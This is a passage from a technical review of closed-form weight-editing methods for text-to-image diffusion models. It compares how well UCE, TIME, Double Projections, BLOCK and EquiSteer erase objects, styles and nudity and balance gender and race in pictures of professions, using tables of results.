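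Erasing an object affected similar objects more than random ones. The score for random other objects fell only from 94.4% to 93.4%, while the score for similar objects fell from 94.5% to 86.0%. The ImageNet classes could not show this kind of side effect, such as damage to motorbikes when someone erases bicycles.

UCE did much worse with art styles. The edited model drew a recognisable version of other artists' styles in only 39.7% of pictures, down from 67.5%, and in 30.2% for similar artists. Gandikota and colleagues had reported small side effects for artists, but they measured how far the pictures changed, whereas Wei and colleagues measured whether a classifier could still identify the artist. A modest visual change can be enough to make a style unrecognisable. MACE, a later method that trains a small add-on for each concept and merges the add-ons with a closed-form step, kept other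 artists' styles recognisable in 62.4% of pictures. UCE did better with celebrities. Erased celebrities were absent from 99.7% of the pictures whose prompts named them, and other celebrities remained at least about as recognisable as before.

### Making preservation exact

UCE penalises changes to preserved concepts but doesn't rule them out, as the second row of the small example shows. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, trace this to the least-squares sum. Minimising the total error can still leave some error on each concept, just as a line fitted to scattered points need not pass through any of them. They prove that the more a preserved concept overlaps with the erased one, after adjusting for everything else on the lists, the more the edit must disturb it.

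Their remedy is a null-space constraint. They write the new matrix as W₀ + ΔW and require ΔWp = 0 for every preserved embedding p. Only then do they look for the change that best redirects the concept c to its destination c\*. Let u be the part of c that is perpendicular to all the preserved embeddings. The answer for a single concept can then be written as

ΔW = W₀(c\* − c)uᵀ / (uᵀu)

For any preserved p, uᵀp is zero, so its output doesn't change. For c, uᵀc equals uᵀu, so the edited matrix maps c exactly to W₀c\*. The update has the same form as ROME's, a column times a row, with u in place of C⁻¹k\*. Liu and Wang's editing method uses the same idea.

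The constraint has its own limits, as the small example shows. If only (0.6, 0.8) is preserved, the method gives the same matrix as before, and (0, 1) still shrinks to a quarter. If (0, 1) is preserved as well, no perpendicular direction is left, so u is zero and the method makes no edit. A null-space method therefore still depends on a good list, and a list that spans the whole space blocks every edit. If u is short but not zero, dividing by uᵀu makes the change large, which can harm concepts that aren't listed. Zhang and colleagues handle long lists by protecting only the strongest directions among the preserved embeddings. This makes preservation approximate again, but with a known bound on the error. They also argue for short lists of related concepts, since erasing a concept mostly affects its neighbours.

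The "double" in the title refers to an optional first step, which builds the destination from several safe concepts. In their main experiments they used one destination per concept and gave UCE the same one, so the constraint is the main difference between the two methods. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over the same ten object classes, the results were:

| Method | Erased object still recognised | Loss of accuracy on the other classes |
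|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.9% | – |
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

Most of UCE's remaining 7.8% comes from the golf ball, which the classifier still recognised in 56% of pictures. Zhang and colleagues had redirected "golf ball" to "sphere", but UCE edits only the last word piece, so the prompt in effect became "golf sphere" and the model still drew golf balls. Likewise, "cassette" remained when "cassette player" was redirected to "box". Gandikota and colleagues had found only 0.8% for the golf ball, so the success of an erasure can depend on the choice of destination. Editing every piece of the name largely solved the problem, but in the one case Zhang and colleagues report, it reduced recognition of other classes by 16.2 points, compared with 3.3 for their own method.

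Even with the constraint, the other classes lost 2.4 points. The guarantee holds for the exact embeddings on the list, but the text encoder makes a word's embedding depend on its position and the words around it. "Church" in the middle of a prompt therefore has a slightly different embedding from the "church" that the editor preserved. The same applies to UCE.

### Models without separate cross-attention

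UCE was designed for models in which the text encoder computes the embeddings once and the image layers use them without changing them. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image together in one transformer, and each layer updates the vectors for both. After the first layer, the vector for "church" is therefore no longer the fixed embedding c that UCE's formula depends on.

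Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem on FLUX by editing the embedding layers of its text encoders, close to where EmbEdit makes its changes, before the encoders add information about position and context. The classifier recognised the ten objects in 90.6% of the unedited model's pictures, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after their own method, Double Projections. UCE removed five objects completely, but the church was still recognised in 63% of pictures, the gas pump in 73% and the golf ball in 76%. Damage to other classes was small for both methods, at 2.2 points for UCE and 0.6 for Double Projections. (The paper's discussion gives 23.9% as UCE's cost to other classes, but its results table shows that this is the share of erased objects still recognised.) On this evidence, incomplete erasure is a bigger problem for UCE on FLUX than damage to other classes.

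Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, edited the key and value matrices instead. They don't explain how they adapted the formula to layers that keep changing the words' vectors. They also tested two sizes of Infinity, a model that builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. A vision-language model labelled the pictures. The table shows how often it did not find the concept meant to be removed, and how often it still found the other objects. The figures for the unedited models are calculated from its accuracy on their pictures.

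| Model | Style absent: unedited / UCE | Object absent: unedited / UCE | Other objects recognised: unedited / UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% / 62% | 6% / 84% | 94% / 82% |
| FLUX | 68% / 67% | 5% / 87% | 95% / 82% |
| Infinity-2B | 61% / 69% | 4% / 72% | 96% / 69% |
| Infinity-8B | 37% / 77% | 4% / 75% | 96% / 69% |

The 67% for styles on FLUX is not a gain, because the unedited model rarely draws a recognisable style. UCE erases the target objects on all four models, but it also degrades other objects on each. The joint processing of text and image can't be the only cause, because UCE did the most damage on Infinity, which computes its text embeddings once and reads them through cross-attention, much as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does. The preservation set may matter too, since Kumar and colleagues filled it with a sample of unrelated words rather than neighbours of the erased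 concept.

UCE cut nudity detections on FLUX from 605 to 173, a larger reduction than it originally achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But FID rose from 21.3 to 30.7, the worst score of any method in that comparison.

Kumar and colleagues also removed up to ten concepts one after another, applying each new edit to the already edited weights. UCE's scores fell sharply as the errors accumulated, but stayed higher when a single calculation removed all the concepts. LocoEdit, a closed-form method that edits only a few layers, showed the same pattern. Anyone who keeps a copy of the original weights can avoid much of the loss by adding the new concept to the list and redoing the calculation from those weights, which takes seconds.

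Two other groups that train new erasing methods for these models describe a similar gap. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count UCE among the older techniques that have clear limits on FLUX. They note that one of FLUX's text encoders, T5, represents sentences more than single words, so it is harder to use similarity to identify concepts unrelated to the erased one. That would also complicate choosing a preservation set. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that the few existing adaptations either erase unreliably or remove too much.

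Kumar and colleagues propose BLOCK, which replaces the layer that carries text into the picture-making part of the model with a trained copy whose features can be switched off individually. On FLUX, the erased object was absent from 93% of pictures, and other objects remained recognisable in 97%. BLOCK takes up to 100 minutes to train for each model and adds up to 0.6 seconds per picture, while UCE takes about five seconds to prepare and adds no time per picture. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK also removed the object less often than UCE, in 68% of pictures compared with 84%, though UCE did more harm to the other objects.

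## Balancing gender and race in pictures of professions

Balancing pictures of a profession requires a partial edit, whereas an edit that turns roses blue should change every picture of a rose. If a model draws almost every nurse as a woman, an edit that makes every nurse a man only replaces one stereotype with another. The edit has to stop where about half the pictures show each gender.

That point is hard to find because an edit to the weights changes the keys and values for "nurse" in the same way for every picture, and whether a given picture shows a man or a woman still depends on the starting noise. In the two-dimensional example, TIME moved the source to (1, 1/(1 + λ)), so λ = 1 puts it halfway to its destination. But a vector halfway between "nurse" and "male nurse" won't necessarily produce half men and half women. The only way to find the right strength is to generate pictures and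 count the men and women in them.

### The bias measure Δ

Orgad and colleagues take the percentage of women, F, in a profession's pictures and compute

Δ = |F − 50| / 50

Δ is 0 when a model draws equal numbers of women and men in a profession, and 1 when it draws only one gender. For example, the unedited model drew 28.8% of lawyers as women, so Δ is (50 − 28.8)/50, or 0.42. A model's overall score is the average over all professions. Δ doesn't show the direction of a bias, so 28.8% and 71.2% women get the same score.

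Chance also raises Δ. Orgad and colleagues calculated it for three batches of about 40 pictures per profession and averaged the results. Forty coin tosses rarely give exactly 20 heads, so even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.13 on average. This is why farmers have a Δ of 0.12 after an edit that brought them to 49.6% women. When the researchers added "male" or "female" at random to the unedited model's prompts, the score was 0.14, which is about as low as this test can go.

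### TIME: a separate strength for each profession

Orgad and colleagues edited 35 professions, each towards its less common gender, for instance from "a nurse" to "a male nurse". They took the stereotypes from a list based on US labour statistics, but went by the model's pictures where these disagreed with the list. For example, the list classes tailors as stereotypically female, but the model drew mostly men.

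For each profession, they ran a binary search for the λ that balanced the pictures for "A photo of a [profession]". They then tested the edit on five other prompts, such as "a nurse laughing". Most professions needed a λ of 10,000 or more, which makes the edit far weaker than the default of 0.1 does.

| Profession | λ | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 20,000 | 2.4% | 49.6% |
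| Housekeeper | 0.01 | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| CEO | 60,000 | 4.0% | 35.2% |
| Lawyer | 100,000 | 28.8% | 61.6% |
| Teacher | 25,000 | 84.8% | 35.2% |
| Nurse | 30,000 | 100.0% | 92.0% |

On average, Δ fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Farmers became almost perfectly balanced, lawyers and teachers overshot, and nurses hardly changed. The search aimed for balance on one prompt, so the result for nurses suggests that a strength that works for one wording can fail for others. Six professions got worse, all of them already close to balance. Cooks, for instance, went from 42.4% women to 66.4%. It would have been better to leave these professions out.

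After the edits, prompts that specified a gender still mostly produced pictures of that gender. When the edit was towards men, prompts for a female member of the profession produced women in 99.7% of pictures, down from 100% before the edit. When it was towards women, prompts for a male member produced men in 88.4% of pictures, down from 94%. After an edit to "physician", the prompt "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women.

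Each of these edits started from a fresh model. When Orgad and colleagues edited all the professions together with a single λ, Δ fell only to 0.48. One reason is that a single λ can't suit both housekeepers and clerks, whose best values were 0.01 and 1,000,000. Another is that edits to one profession spilled over into others, so editing software developers towards women also produced more female CEOs. This spillover was strongest between professions with the same stereotypical gender, perhaps because their embeddings overlap more. Orgad and colleagues note that it is debatable whether the spillover is unwanted, but it makes the final ratios hard to control.

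### UCE: measure, adjust and preserve

UCE deals with spillover by balancing the professions in rounds. For a profession with embedding c, it sets the target output to

v\* = W₀(c + α₁a₁ + … + αₚaₚ)

where a₁ to aₚ are the embeddings of attribute words such as "male" and "female", and each α sets how much of that attribute to add. Because the sum can have any number of terms, UCE can balance several racial groups at once, whereas TIME can only push towards one alternative. Gandikota and colleagues find the α values with a loop:

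1. Generate pictures of each profession on the edit list, and use CLIP to measure the ratios.
2. Move any profession within five percentage points of its target to the preservation set.
3. For the rest, adjust each α in proportion to the gap between the current and desired ratios.
4. Apply UCE's formula, and repeat until the edit list is empty.

The printed algorithm has a sign problem in step 3, where it multiplies a step size η by the current ratio minus the desired one. If 90% of CEOs are men and the target is 50%, the correction for "male" is 0.4η, so a positive η would make the model draw even more men. The algorithm should subtract the current ratio from the desired one, or η should be negative.

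Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 pictures per profession and calculated Δ for several methods. One of them was TIME with UCE's preservation term added.

| Profession | Unedited | TIME | TIME with preservation | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Lawyer | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
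| Average of all professions | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Adding preservation to TIME lowers the average from 0.44 to 0.31, which accounts for more than half of UCE's improvement over TIME. TIME with preservation beat UCE on 14 of the 36 professions in the full table. UCE also worsened the balance for three professions (counselors, clerks and writers), which again had started close to balance.

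A profession leaves UCE's edit list once it is within five points of the target, a Δ of at most 0.10. In the final test, only ten of the 36 professions scored that low. Later edits may have disturbed professions that were already balanced, or the loop may have generated too few pictures to measure the ratios well. Combining the balancing with the nudity edit and the erasure of 100 artists raised the average Δ only slightly, to 0.27.

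UCE's 0.22 is not comparable to the 0.28 that TIME achieved in its own paper. The papers generated different sets of pictures, and their scores differ even before any edit. Bakers, for example, have a Δ of 0.13 in the TIME paper and 0.81 in the UCE paper. TIME's 0.28 also comes from editing one profession at a time. Its score in the UCE paper is 0.44, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to interference between professions. That is closer to the 0.48 from editing them all together.

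### Tests by other groups

Belinkov and colleagues compared both methods with EmbEdit. To balance a profession by gender, they adjusted the starting vector of its name until the text encoder's output for the profession was equally far from its outputs for the two genders. The table shows the percentage of women in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of the six professions they report.

| Profession | Unedited | TIME | UCE | EmbEdit |
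|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 77.1% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 49.3% |
| CEO | 5.6% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Teacher | 80.6% | 24.2% | 70.4% | 57.6% |
| Lawyer | 29.9% | 59.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Housekeeper | 97.2% | 86.7% | 78.6% | 43.8% |
| Farmer | 3.5% | 48.4% | 31.0% | 55.6% |

The average Δ was 0.31 for TIME, 0.39 for UCE and 0.12 for EmbEdit. He and his colleagues give 0.60 for the unedited model, but the six percentages they list for it give an average of 0.72, so all three methods helped more than the 0.60 figure implies. TIME did better than UCE here, the reverse of the ranking in the UCE paper, but six professions are too few to establish which is better. EmbEdit did best only when tuned by hand. Its automatic version scored 0.44, worse than both older methods, and 91.7% of the housekeepers it produced were women.

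UCE did much worse in *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 1,000 Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures for each of eight professions. The paper's bias measure runs only to 0.5, so the figures here are doubled to match Δ. The unedited model scored 0.81 and UCE 0.80. With UCE, the CLIP score also fell from 26.4 to 18.1, which means the pictures no longer matched ordinary prompts well. This drop is almost as large as the one Gandikota and colleagues saw after erasing 500 artists, so the edit had probably damaged the model, and the result may be weak evidence of how UCE performs when it works properly. It does show that the method can fail badly outside its original setup.

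EquiSteer, the method Gaintseva and colleagues propose, balances gender by choosing one at random for each picture, so it doesn't have to stop an edit halfway. It removes any existing gender signal from the outputs of the cross-attention layers and adds a vector for the chosen gender. A check at the first denoising step switches the method off if the prompt already specifies a gender. EquiSteer scored 0.10 on the doubled scale. However, it has to run every time the model makes a picture, while TIME and UCE build the change into the weights. It also makes one decision for the whole picture, so it can't treat two people in a scene separately.

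Newer models are still biased. On the doubled scale, the unedited SDXL scored 0.76, and SANA, a more recent model, scored 0.95. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found severe gender bias in FLUX for professions such as carpenter and judge.

### What the scores leave out

All these gender scores divide people into men and women. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes non-binary people, but warn that editing towards a "non-binary" appearance could create new stereotypes. TIME and UCE can balance only attributes that the person editing the model names. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces SelfDebias, a method that looks for imbalances that nobody has specified. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", it reduced the share of scenes without people from 62.5% to 50%, in a sample of only 32 pictures.

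CLIP seems to classify gender in these pictures reasonably well. He and colleagues checked 100 of its labels by hand, including labels for short-haired women and long-haired men, and found no errors. But Orgad and colleagues had to drop the profession "mover" because CLIP couldn't classify pictures of movers. Both TIME and UCE use CLIP to tune the edit and then to score it, so any systematic error would affect both steps and go unnoticed.

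Race is harder to measure than gender. Gandikota and colleagues considered CLIP and even people too unreliable at judging race from a picture so, like He and colleagues, they only show example pictures, which look more diverse after the edit. *ACE* (2025) and EquiSteer report figures for race based on CLIP. When Gaintseva and colleagues checked CLIP against GPT-4o, whose labels they had compared with those of two human annotators, they found that CLIP often missed some racial groups. EquiSteer's improvement was at least as large with GPT-4o as the judge, but UCE's own paper has no comparable figures for racial balancing.

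An average over several prompts can hide large differences between them. Orgad and colleagues found 76% women for "a painting of a designer" but 16% for "a designer laughing". Adding a word unrelated to gender can also shift the ratio. Gandikota and colleagues got 50% men for "person" but 88% for "successful person", so balancing "lawyer" may not balance "successful lawyer".

Balancing one attribute can bias another. In the same paper, 48% of the pictures of "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% for "a native american person". A model that draws more Native American doctors to improve racial balance could therefore also draw more male doctors. Detecting this requires counting each combination of gender and race, because a model that draws equal numbers of men and women, and of each race, could still draw every Native American doctor as a man.

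### Whether the target should be an equal split

Orgad and colleagues argue that as companies use these models in marketing and media, stereotyped pictures can reinforce stereotypes. They want a model that makes no assumption about gender when the prompt doesn't mention it, and they test for this by checking for a 50-50 split. Gaintseva and colleagues go further and define fairness as closeness to an equal split.

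Gandikota and colleagues also cite evidence that image models exaggerate stereotypes beyond the imbalances in their training data. This is a reason to reduce the skew, but not necessarily to aim for 50-50, because matching each profession's actual workforce would also remove the exaggeration. But a model that matched the workforce would still draw mostly male carpenters and female nurses, the kind of default Orgad and colleagues want to remove. UCE's formula works with any target ratio, so whoever edits the model can choose the ratio.

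An equal split by race also depends on which categories the editor chooses. Gandikota and colleagues list White, Black, American Indian, Native American and Asian. "American Indian" and "Native American" usually refer to the same people, so an equal split over this list would give them 40% of the pictures. Gaintseva and colleagues use White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino, with no category for Native Americans.
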